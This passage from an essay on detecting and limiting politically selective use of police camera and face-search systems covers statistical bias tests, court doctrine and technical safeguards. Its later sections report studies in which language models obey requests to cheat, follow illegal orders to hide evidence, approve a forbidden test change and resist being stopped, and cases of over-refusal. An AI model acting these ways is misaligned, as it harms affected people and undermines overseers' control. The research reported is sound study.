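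Hit rates can mislead too, because they average the results of all searches and don't show how likely contraband must seem before an officer will search. Pierson and colleagues imagine white drivers who have either a 5% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers who have either a 5% or a 50% chance. An officer who searches everyone above 10% applies the same standard to both groups. But 75% of the searches of white drivers will find contraband and only 50% of those of Black drivers will, so comparing hit rates will wrongly suggest bias. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality, and it can also hide real bias.

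The last row of the table comes from a threshold test, which uses search rates and hit rates together to estimate how much evidence officers required before a search. Its estimates suggest that officers required less evidence to search both Black and Hispanic drivers. But the test has to assume how risk is distributed within each group, and Gaebler and Goel (2024) warn in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that the estimates are sensitive to that assumption.

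Gaebler and Goel offer a simpler rule. They infer discrimination only when police search a group more often and those searches turn up contraband less often. If officers apply one standard to everyone, they will search Hispanic drivers less often than white drivers when Hispanic drivers carry contraband less often. When Hispanic drivers carry it more often, searches of them will succeed at least as often. A single standard therefore cannot produce both a higher search rate and a lower success rate. Under this rule, the totals in the table indicate discrimination against Hispanic drivers but are inconclusive for Black drivers.

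The proof requires that, as risk rises, the share of people at that level of risk who belong to a given group steadily rises or steadily falls. Gaebler and Goel found that this roughly holds in data on lending, law students, bail and police stops. They applied the rule to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. The condition can fail when officers judge one group's risk much more accurately than another's, as they might if they had informants among the climate protesters and none among the farmers.

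Any test based on hit rates also needs a hit that the operators cannot manufacture, such as a gun found in a searched car. "Suspected conspiracy" does not qualify, because a unit that wants to see protesters in court can count it as a success whenever it likes.

### The people police let pass

All these comparisons of searches start from people police had already chosen to stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, showed how badly that can distort the result. Suppose that at each road blockade 100 people throw stones and another 100 stand in the road. Police detain all the stone-throwers, but detain those standing in the road only at the climate blockade. They then use force on 30% of the stone-throwers and 10% of the other detainees.

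Police used force on ten climate protesters whom they would have left alone at the farmers' blockade, but anyone who analyses the police records will conclude that police were gentler with the protesters. The records will list force against 30 of 100 detained farmers (30%) and 40 of 200 detained protesters (20%). These groups aren't comparable, because all the detained farmers had thrown stones, while half of the detained protesters had done nothing violent.

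Controlling for more variables often doesn't solve this, because officers record little about what made them suspicious and nothing about the people they let pass. Knox and colleagues reanalysed about five million pedestrian stops in New York from 2003 to 2013. A conventional analysis implied that about 10% of uses of force against Black and Hispanic people were discriminatory, but their estimate was 39% after they corrected for biased stops.

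The correction relies on an estimate from earlier research that about 32% of stops of Black people would not have happened to white people in the same circumstances. It also assumes that police never stop a white person where they would have let a Black or Hispanic person pass. The exact figure of 39% is therefore open to question, but the direction of the error is much less so. Analysts can avoid the correction by assuming that race is effectively random among the people police stopped, after controlling for the recorded facts. *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, a later defence of the argument, holds that this works only if two separate biases happen to cancel exactly.

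### Darkness, matched shifts and planted cases

Donahue avoids the selection problem by comparing Florida traffic stops before and after sunset. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway introduced this method, known as the veil-of-darkness test, in 2006. In Texas, about 25% of the drivers stopped just before sunset were Black, compared with about 20% just after dusk, according to Stanford University's *Stanford Open Policing Project analyzed data from nearly 100 million traffic stops*. Careful versions of the test compare stops at the same time of day in different seasons, since 8 p.m. may be light in May but is dark in February.

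The test assumes that the mix of people on the street doesn't change at sunset and that darkness hides race. Street lighting weakens the second assumption. The test also has little statistical power, because most stops don't happen near twilight. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (Yuan and Ye, 2026) could keep only 146,491 of 723,553 stops in New York.

Yuan and Ye also found that researchers who run a threshold test separately on daylight and darkness can break the first assumption without noticing. The estimated risk for the same racial group differed greatly between the two. Their version holds the risk constant and requires officers' standards to be no higher in the dark. In simulations, it found more of the biased precincts than the usual test did, but Yuan and Ye had generated the data to fit these same assumptions.

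Darkness doesn't hide a person's identity from an analyst whose software supplies the name, but a city could have the software omit names and affiliations from a random half of the alerts until the analyst had decided whether to follow them up. If analysts followed up 30% of the climate protesters' alerts and 20% of the farmers' when they could see who was involved, but 25% of each when they couldn't, knowing the identities must have affected their decisions.

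Another approach compares different stops of the same driver. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (2024) identified 54,170 drivers in three states whom officers had recorded as white at one stop and Hispanic at another. Officers were more likely to search or arrest these drivers when they perceived them as Hispanic. An innocent explanation is that a search gives an officer more time to look at the driver and change the recorded race. The researchers could examine this only in Arizona, the one state that recorded how long stops lasted.

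Comparing officers on similar shifts, as Ba and colleagues did, also avoids the need for the missing denominator, but it can't detect a preference that all the officers share. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) makes the same objection to a related test, which compares how officers of different races rank groups of drivers by search rate and hit rate. A difference between officers also doesn't reveal its cause. An earlier study of Chicago shifts could not establish bias or intent, as the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Diversity in Policing Can Improve Police-Civilian Interactions* (2021) explains.

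Outsiders can create the denominator themselves by planting test cases, which are requests to officials that differ only in who seems to be asking. For their 2015 paper *What Do I Need to Vote?*, White, Nathan and Faller emailed more than 7,000 local election officials in 48 states. In one version of the email, reproduced in EVIC's *New article on bias in service provision from LEOs*, the writer mentioned hearing about voter ID laws and asked what was needed to vote. Some emails were signed with Latino names such as Jose Martinez, and others with names such as Jake Mueller. Officials were significantly less likely to answer the senders with Latino names, and gave them poorer answers.

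Because the researchers chose at random which name each official saw, only the name can systematically explain the gap. This makes planted cases the most convincing of these methods, but they need a large sample, such as thousands of offices, because one unanswered email proves nothing about the official who received it. Outsiders can also test only services that anyone may ask for, and can't, for example, stage a crime to see whether police investigate it.

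A city auditor with access to the software could go further and send the camera unit matched alerts about invented people, half presented as climate protesters and half as farmers. The auditor would have to cancel each alert before a patrol set out, and vary the details so analysts didn't recognise the tests.

### What a log of alerts adds

Knox and colleagues recommended counting everyone police could have stopped, for instance with highway cameras. Pradhi Aggarwal and colleagues did something similar for speeding in Florida in *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025). They studied 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose phones transmitted their positions every ten seconds (Beckwith, *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*). This showed the researchers which drivers had been speeding, including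 those police had not stopped. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and paid 23% to 34% more in fines.

The researchers needed no help from the officers. According to Lyft, they got the ticket records through a public records request and the drivers' races from voter registrations. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute cautions that the result may not hold for other drivers or other states.

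An AI system can produce this kind of evidence routinely, if it records every alert it raises, including those that nobody opened. Suppose the camera software raises 1,000 alerts about climate protesters and 1,000 about farmers, all with similar scores and for the same suspected offences. Analysts follow up 30% of the first and 20% of the second. To see whether chance could explain the gap, an outsider divides it by its standard error, a measure of how much such a gap would vary by luck:

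√(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

The gap of 0.10 is about 5.2 times that. With fewer alerts the same gap means much less.

| Alerts about each group | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Odds of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.6 points | 1.2 | About 1 in 4 |
| 150 | 5.0 points | 2.0 | About 1 in 20 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 5.2 | About 1 in 5 million |

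With 50 alerts about each group, the gap could easily be due to chance. With 150, it barely reaches the usual threshold of two standard errors, and a real gap of ten points would miss that threshold about half the time. If a few analysts handle most of the alerts, the results are less certain than these figures suggest.

A difference of 5.2 standard errors rules out chance, but not other causes. If farmers block roads at dawn, when only one analyst is on duty, alerts about them may expire for lack of staff. The outsider should compare alerts from the same hours. The outsider should also count what happened after an analyst opened each alert, because analysts who know that someone is counting opened alerts can open every one about farmers and close it ten seconds later.

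The outside reviewer also needs to know who belongs to which group, and shouldn't rely on the operators for that. Pierson and colleagues found that state patrol officers in Texas had recorded only 37% of drivers with typically Hispanic surnames as Hispanic, compared with 79% in Arizona and 70% in Colorado. The Texas officers had recorded many of the rest as white. A list of people's politics is dangerous to keep, however, so it is better for the reviewer to hold the labels, add them for the analysis, and then delete them.

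### When the alerts are no help

A log of alerts supplies the denominator only when the software decides whom to flag. If analysts choose whom to search for, the log lists only the 60 protesters and 10 farmers they picked, so the reporter still doesn't know how many others they could have searched for. An outsider can sometimes build a separate list, such as everyone with an outstanding warrant for blocking a road, and check what share of each group the analysts looked up.

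The alerts may also be skewed before an analyst sees them, for example if the risk score counts protesters' arrests but not farmers' fines. Suppose 1,000 protesters and 1,000 farmers have behaved alike, but the score triggers alerts for all the protesters and only 200 farmers. If analysts follow up 30% of each group's alerts, the log will look fair because the rates are equal, even though police have investigated 300 protesters and 60 farmers.

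This is Knox and colleagues' selection problem again, with software in place of the officer who decides whom to stop. To detect it, the outsider needs the scores of people who fell below the threshold and the data used to calculate them. Camera placement can have the same effect, because a system with ten cameras near the climate group's office and none near the farmers' union will never flag most of the farmers.

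### Telling the people affected

People who don't know that police searched for them can't complain about the search. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 surveillance. The US Supreme Court dismissed the case because the challengers couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to.

Federal wiretap law requires notice to the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the order ends, unless a judge postpones the notice. A city could adopt the same rule for face searches. Britain instead lets anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without proof. EU law lets people ask police what data they hold on them and complain to a data protection authority, though police can refuse to answer to protect an investigation. The EU's AI Act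 adds a right to complain to the national authority that enforces it.

Notifying people individually that they were searched is a weak way to expose selective enforcement. A protester who learns of a search of her movements doesn't know that nobody searched for the farmers, and that search may have been proper. She can recognise the pattern only if the city also publishes how often analysts follow up alerts about different groups, with enough detail on scores and offences for someone to check the comparison.

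### What a court will ask for

In the 1880s, San Francisco required anyone who ran a laundry in a wooden building to get permission from the city's supervisors. The supervisors refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of about 80 others. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that a law that is fair on its face still denies equal protection if officials apply it "with an evil eye and an unequal hand", a principle American courts have accepted ever since. The laundry owners could prove their case because everyone had to apply, which left a record of each refusal and approval.

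Defendants in criminal cases rarely have such a record. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants charged with crack cocaine offences in Los Angeles asked for the prosecutors' files to find out whether race had influenced the charges. They had evidence that the defendant was Black in all 24 such cases the federal public defender's office closed in 1991. The Supreme Court said this wasn't enough. Before a court orders disclosure, defendants must already have some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of another race and did not.

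Some courts have since relaxed this for claims against police. Three federal appeals courts did so in cases where agents had recruited people, most of them Black or Hispanic, to rob drug houses that didn't exist. The Seventh Circuit held in *United States v. Davis* (2015) that police and federal agents don't deserve the deference that prosecutors get. In *United States v. Washington* (2017) and *United States v. Sellers* (2018), the Third and Ninth Circuits allowed judges to order disclosure even if the defendant can't identify similar people whom agents left alone. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in *Commonwealth v. Long* (2020) that a driver can challenge a traffic stop as discriminatory without statistics. If the circumstances of the stop reasonably suggest that race played a part, the prosecution has to rebut the inference.

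Getting the files is still much easier than winning a selective enforcement claim. In 2020 police in Richmond, Virginia, tried to stop Keith Moore, a Black driver, who fled and left a gun in his car. His expert found that 77% of the drivers in about 2,500 stops were Black, in a city where Black and white residents each make up about half the population. In *US v. Moore*, the trial judge noted that the appeals court had suggested it would be impossible for a driver to identify similar drivers whom police had let pass. The judge dismissed the charge in 2024.

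The appeals court reversed him unanimously. In *United States v. Keith Moore*, Judge Niemeyer (2025) required "clear evidence" both that the stop had a discriminatory effect and that the officers acted because of race. He wrote that the lack of a benchmark does not always defeat such a claim, but Moore's expert had no data on how many of Richmond's drivers were Black and had not controlled for crime or poverty. The officers also had an obvious reason for the stop, since they had seen the same temporary tag number on two other cars that evening. According to the UNC School of Government's *Case Summaries* (2025), the lack of any evidence that race had motivated these officers defeated the claim.

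An alert log would remove much of the weakness in a case like Moore's. A climate protester could point to farmers with the same score, for the same offence, whose alerts the same analyst had closed on the same night. That is close to the evidence *Armstrong* requires. *New data fill long-standing gaps in the study of policing* (2025), Knox and Mummolo's commentary on the Florida study, calls such comparisons critical in lawsuits over discriminatory policing. To prove why the analyst closed those alerts, the protester would still need messages, testimony or a revealing entry in the reason box.

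People singled out for their opinions may not have to prove officials' motive. In the summer of 2020, protesters in Washington, DC, painted and chalked "Black Lives Matter" on streets and buildings, and police allegedly arrested none of them for defacing property. That August, police arrested two anti-abortion activists who were chalking "Black Pre-Born Lives Matter" on a pavement. In *Frederick Douglass Foundation v. District of Columbia* (2023), a federal appeals court rejected the activists' equal protection claim because they had not plausibly alleged a discriminatory motive. It let their free speech claim proceed, holding that enforcement that discriminates by viewpoint can violate the First Amendment whatever the motive. In *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people who say police arrested them for their speech need not find someone who did almost exactly the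 same thing and went free.

Courts offer much less help against officials who go easy on their allies. A shopkeeper who lost a week's trade to a blockade generally can't sue to make police investigate it, because the Supreme Court has long held that private citizens have no legal interest in the prosecution of someone else. It applied similar reasoning in *United States v. Texas* (2023), when it dismissed a suit by Texas and Louisiana to make the Biden administration carry out more immigration arrests. If an alert log shows that analysts ignore one side's offences, the shopkeeper will usually have to take the figures to the city council, the state attorney general or the press.

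## Build limits that operators cannot waive

A protester whom the analysts singled out may eventually win in court, but by then they already know where she went. A city can also set limits that take effect before a search, either by making the search impossible or by requiring a key that the police department doesn't hold. An analyst can't waive such a limit, even if he wants to track the mayor's rival. Someone can always change the limit, though, so its strength depends on who can change it and who would notice.

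### Data that nobody kept

The firmest limit is not to keep the data. If the camera system deletes its recordings after three days, an analyst can't use it to find out whom the rival met last month, and neither can the police chief, the software supplier or a judge.

New Hampshire applies this to number plates by requiring police to delete each plate they scan within three minutes, unless it leads to an arrest or citation or matches a wanted or missing vehicle. An officer can learn that a stolen car has just driven past, but can't look up where an ex-wife drove last week. Similarly, when a federal grand jury demanded the messaging service Signal's records on a user in 2016, Signal could supply only the times when the user had created the account and last connected, because it had kept nothing else.

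A promise not to misuse stored data is a much weaker safeguard than not collecting it. The US Census Bureau promised confidentiality to people who answered the 1940 census. Congress suspended the legal protection behind that promise in 1942, and the next year the bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area, apparently without breaking any law. Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found the evidence in archives and published it in 2007. The bureau would have had no such list to hand over if the census hadn't asked about race.

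Because footage is deleted, a detective who gets a lead six weeks after a murder will find none, and neither will a defendant whom it might have cleared. A city can reduce this loss by letting police preserve recordings from around a crime scene before the deletion deadline.

A later council can extend the three-day limit, but only for recordings made from then on. Nobody can recover what the system has already deleted, so deletion also protects people from future governments.

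### Searches that the system cannot run

If a city needs to keep the data, it can still choose software that can't run certain kinds of search. American gun records have an unusual limit of this kind, which conservatives fought for. Congress bars the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) from building a central registry of gun owners. When a gun shop closes, ATF receives its sales records but stores them as images that staff can't search by a buyer's name. To trace a gun from a crime scene, staff find the shop's file and page through it. Gun-control groups complain that this slows murder investigations, but it also prevents ATF agents of any political leaning from using these files to list a county's gun owners.

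The restriction still needed an outside check. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that ATF had broken it by gathering electronic records from some closed gun shops on one server. ATF deleted those records.

A city could buy camera software that compares passing faces with a list of wanted people but can't trace any other face back through the recordings. Analysts could still find fugitives, but the list would need protection, such as a rule that only a court can add a name. The city could also refuse to connect out-of-state agencies to its cameras, which is simpler than judging their reasons for wanting access.

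The person who can change a block is often an administrator in the police department. In that case, the block restrains the analysts but not the chief. The city can write into its contract that the supplier will lift a block only after a public vote of the council, and that the system will automatically notify the state auditor.

### Caps on volume

A cap limits how many people a unit can search for, whatever the reason. Suppose the camera unit may search for 300 people a day and needs 200 of those searches for genuine cases. With the remaining 100, analysts would need 300 days to trace 30,000 people who joined a march. But they could find the mayor's rival with one search, so a cap protects crowds but not a single target.

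A city should cap the number of people whose movements the unit sees, because a cap on targets can look strict and still limit very little. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 stopped the National Security Agency (NSA) from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The agency had to get a court order for a specific target, but it could then obtain the records of that target's contacts and of the contacts' contacts. If everyone has 100 contacts, one target leads to 100 people and then to as many as 10,000. In 2016 the NSA had 42 targets and received more than 151 million call records, though that total includes many duplicates.

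A cap on searches has to be adjustable, because a bombing may justify thousands in a day. If the chief can raise it alone and indefinitely, it restrains only the analysts. The city could let the chief raise it for 24 hours, with immediate notice to the outside reviewer, and require a judge's consent for anything longer.

### Keys held by a separate body

An approval key is the weakest of these limits, because the people who hold it can approve access. But a judge who refuses an ordinary warrant relies on the police to obey, whereas encrypted recordings stay unreadable until the keyholders use the key.

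The city can split the key so that no single holder can use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The city draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives three people one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. One person learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use the same idea with much larger numbers.

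The internet's address system has a similar arrangement. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates it, keeps copies of a master signing key at two guarded sites. Each site has seven outside volunteers with credentials, and at least three must take part before anyone can use the key.

For the cameras, the city might give shares of the key to the county court, the public defender and the state auditor, and require any two of them to approve a search. Suppose each is unreachable for 10% of urgent requests at night, independently of the others. Then 2.8% of those requests would fail, compared with 19% if the city had only two keyholders and needed both. But adding the third keyholder also makes improper searches more likely to go ahead. If each keyholder would approve an improper search 10% of the time, again independently, the chance that it goes ahead rises from 1% to 2.8%.

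| Limit | Search for one rival | Searches of a whole march | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data deleted early | Impossible for the deleted period | Impossible for the deleted period | The council or state, for future recordings only |
| Class of search blocked | Impossible if the block covers it | Impossible if the block covers it | An administrator, unless the contract or law requires a public vote |
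| Cap on volume | Possible | Very slow | The chief for a day, a judge for longer |
| Approval key | Possible if enough keyholders consent | Possible if enough keyholders consent | The keyholders in each case, and whoever can replace them |

### AI models trained to refuse

Deletion, blocks and caps affect proper and improper searches of the same kind equally. A language model might be able to distinguish between them, because it can read the request and the case file. If the city has a model run the searches, the model might refuse to look for the mayor's rival. That could restore some of the protection lost when one person no longer needs many others to cooperate.

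The AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to refuse in this way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that the company tries to train into them. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

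The constitution mostly relies on judgement. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but they think rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw. They keep a few absolute prohibitions for extreme cases, including one against helping anyone illegitimately seize sweeping control over society. A mayor's request to have a rival followed falls well short of that, so Claude would have to weigh it.

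Anthropic concedes that its training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as intended. Its constitution for Claude covers models on general release, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, so a police force that buys a specialised model should ask how that model differs. Anthropic also expects to change the constitution.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed a standard that depends less on a company's values. They argue that developers should design AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the person in charge. Their argument starts from the law on human agents, such as employees (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025). That law assumes that employees have their own duty to obey the law and are answerable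 for breaking it, which stops employers from profiting by having someone else do the illegal work. Using AI agents with no such duty would remove that protection.

This standard fits a definition of misuse based on law, and a model that followed it would treat a search for climate protesters the same as a search for farmers. But the standard is hard to apply. Forethought's open questions include which laws the AI should follow and how it should decide whether an action is likely to break one. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on intent, which doesn't transfer easily to software, and that some conduct is harmless when a person does it but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, an officer may lawfully watch one person cross a public square, but legislators probably didn't anticipate a system that watches everyone in every square.

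### Whether models refuse in practice

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) compared how people and language models respond when someone tells them to cheat. In one task, participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned more for reporting higher numbers. In the other, they declared earnings on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Some participants wrote instructions for an agent who would report for them. The agent was either a language model or another person, who could earn a bonus by following the instructions.

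The table shows how often agents obeyed requests to cheat as much as possible, as reported in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

| Task | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Both people and GPT-4 followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When Köbis and colleagues then ran the die-roll requests on more models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79%.

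Warnings reduced compliance but usually did not end it. A sentence that explicitly forbade misreporting die rolls worked better than a general reminder about fairness, and it worked best when the researchers added it to the user's instructions. GPT-4, the oldest model, responded most readily to warnings. A city that relies on a model to refuse political searches should therefore explicitly forbid those searches and test whether the instruction works.

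The people giving the orders cheated more when they could be vague. 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls, about 75% when they had to tell a machine exactly what to report for each roll, and only about 15% when they could turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". This suggests that a camera system should make people name whom they want to find and why. Otherwise, a chief could tell an AI agent to "reduce disruption at protests", and the agent might follow a particular organiser without the chief having to ask for it.

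The participants were playing for small sums, and all four models are now old. Later tests show that models differ widely. *I must delete the evidence* (April 2026) describes a scenario in which a chief executive orders an AI agent to help cover up fraud and violence. The table gives the paper's results from ten runs of each model.

| Model | Runs in which it followed the illegal order |
|---|---|
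| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3, GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro | 9 |
| GLM 4.7 | 10 |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 almost always cheated on the die rolls but never helped to hide the violence. Perhaps it refused only when the harm was obvious. If so, a model used by the camera unit might comply with a harmful request for the past month's sightings of one face, because the request looks like routine work.

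The newest models resist pressure better. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a November benchmark, frontier models passed at least 93% of the tests on resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct. Open-weight models resisted the pressure in 75% of tests. But models sometimes gave way when a teammate took the improper step itself and asked only for approval. Claude Opus approved a colleague's change to a software test three times, although its instructions forbade such changes. It refused every time when switching off a check could hurt someone.

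This failure matters because approving what someone else proposes is the job of a human in the loop. If a city replaces its second analyst with a model, it can't assume the model will refuse to approve a bad search just because it would refuse to run one.

A model that refuses improper orders should still stop when people tell it to. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) tests these two behaviors separately and finds that over half of the models complied with instructions in a way that made them exploitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini resisted those instructions but also refused to be stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted them just as firmly but let the user stop it, so developers can apparently build a model that does both.

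### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also forbid certain uses by contract. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested such a limit. The facts below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department had its own version, Claude Gov. Anthropic allowed the department some uses that were forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

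Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The department believed that a supplier should have no say over lawful operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael feared that Claude might fail during one. After the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the military had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael told a podcast that he had wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight" (Fortune, 2026). He also said that Anthropic had expected the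 department to call it in real time for any exception to its two bans.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March.

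Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, and set aside a designation made under an older procurement law. The judge noted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

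On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover deceptive sabotage, not a company that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

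On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The September ruling stands for now.

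The contract was a weak safeguard even before the dispute. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Compliance therefore depended on the department's own staff. If they had wanted to break the terms, only refusals trained into the model might have stopped them.

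A refusal trained into the model would be firmer, but the appeals court's reasoning may put it at legal risk too. Anthropic said it could not switch off a model it had already delivered. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. By that reasoning, the department could perhaps treat a refusal trained into the next version as a supply chain risk, whatever Anthropic's motive.

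### Why commanders resist the check on themselves

Torges looks for a solution in nuclear command, which also puts overwhelming force in the hands of a few people. Nuclear states have developed three kinds of safeguard that an army could apply to AI:

- Integrity of command makes sure that weapons respond only to genuine orders, for example by checking a cryptographic signature.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one person or machine can reach, so that a single breach doesn't expose everything.
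- Soundness of command checks the order itself. Several people have to agree before the force acts, or those lower down can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

The equivalents for a city's cameras would be secure logins, a limit on how many cameras each analyst can access, and a key held outside the department. Only the outside key can stop a mayor from misusing the cameras. A mayor would gladly pay for the logins and the limit, because they stop hackers and rogue analysts who might use the cameras against him.

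That is why commanders resist soundness of command, as Torges explains, and they usually have to agree before anyone can introduce it. American nuclear practice follows this pattern. Two officers in a launch centre have to act together to fire a land-based missile, but the president can order the launch alone. Bills to require Congress's approval for a nuclear first strike have failed under presidents of both parties. Hegseth made much the same objection when he told Anthropic's representatives that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

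A legislature can impose such a check without the commander's consent, though an executive may be able to veto the law. The best time to pass it is probably before an election that either side could win, when neither side knows whether the check will restrain its own mayor or its opponent's.

### Company values and elected government

Hegseth's objection has some force, because voters chose the president and can't vote out Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier's power to withhold technology creates a risk even if the supplier means no harm. People who welcome Anthropic's limits might feel differently about a company that refused to help a Democratic administration trace illegal guns.

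Anthropic's two bans also covered lawful uses, so they went further than preventing misuse. But "all lawful uses" lets the department's own lawyers decide what is lawful until a court hears a case, and people who don't know the government has watched them rarely get one heard.

A government that dislikes a general rule published in advance can buy elsewhere before it depends on the product, but it can't plan around a company that judges individual operations during a war. The ban on mass surveillance was a general rule, while the phone calls Michael described would have been closer to a veto over operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

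An agency can also escape a company's limits by choosing a different product, and the results for illegal orders show how much the choice matters. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was working on several replacement models by mid-March, though an official said it would take more than a month to begin the switch in operations in Iran. Scientific American explains that staff have to remove the connections to Claude piece by piece, and that a replacement must pass strict security reviews before they can use it on a classified system. A supplier's refusal can therefore give Congress or the press some time to react, but only until a replacement is in place.

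A law that binds every supplier and agency would answer both objections, since elected representatives would write it and an agency couldn't avoid it by changing products. In the United States, the main rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive that the department could rescind at any time. Forethought suggests limits on where such weapons can operate and on how much autonomous force one person can command, along with a requirement for several people's approval. Congress could add these to its annual defence bill.

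### Wrong refusals and missing context

A model that refuses too readily will block lawful work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models also refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd.

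Since nearly all requests are proper, most of even an accurate model's refusals will be wrong. Suppose analysts make 100,000 searches a year, of which 10 are improper, and the model refuses 90% of the improper ones and 1% of the rest. It will correctly refuse nine searches and wrongly refuse about 1,000. If each refusal were final, the police would soon demand a different model. If each went to an outside reviewer instead, one person could handle the roughly three cases a day. The model should refuse openly, so that an analyst looking for a missing child knows at once to call the reviewer.

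The model may also have too little information to refuse. It receives only a photograph and a case number, while the analyst may recognise the rival from television and have heard the mayor complain about him that morning.

The city can supply some of the missing context. The software that checks case numbers against the department's files could also check searches against a protected list of elected officials, candidates and journalists, and neither check needs a language model. The outside reviewer would keep the list, and the software would send any search for a listed person to the keyholders.
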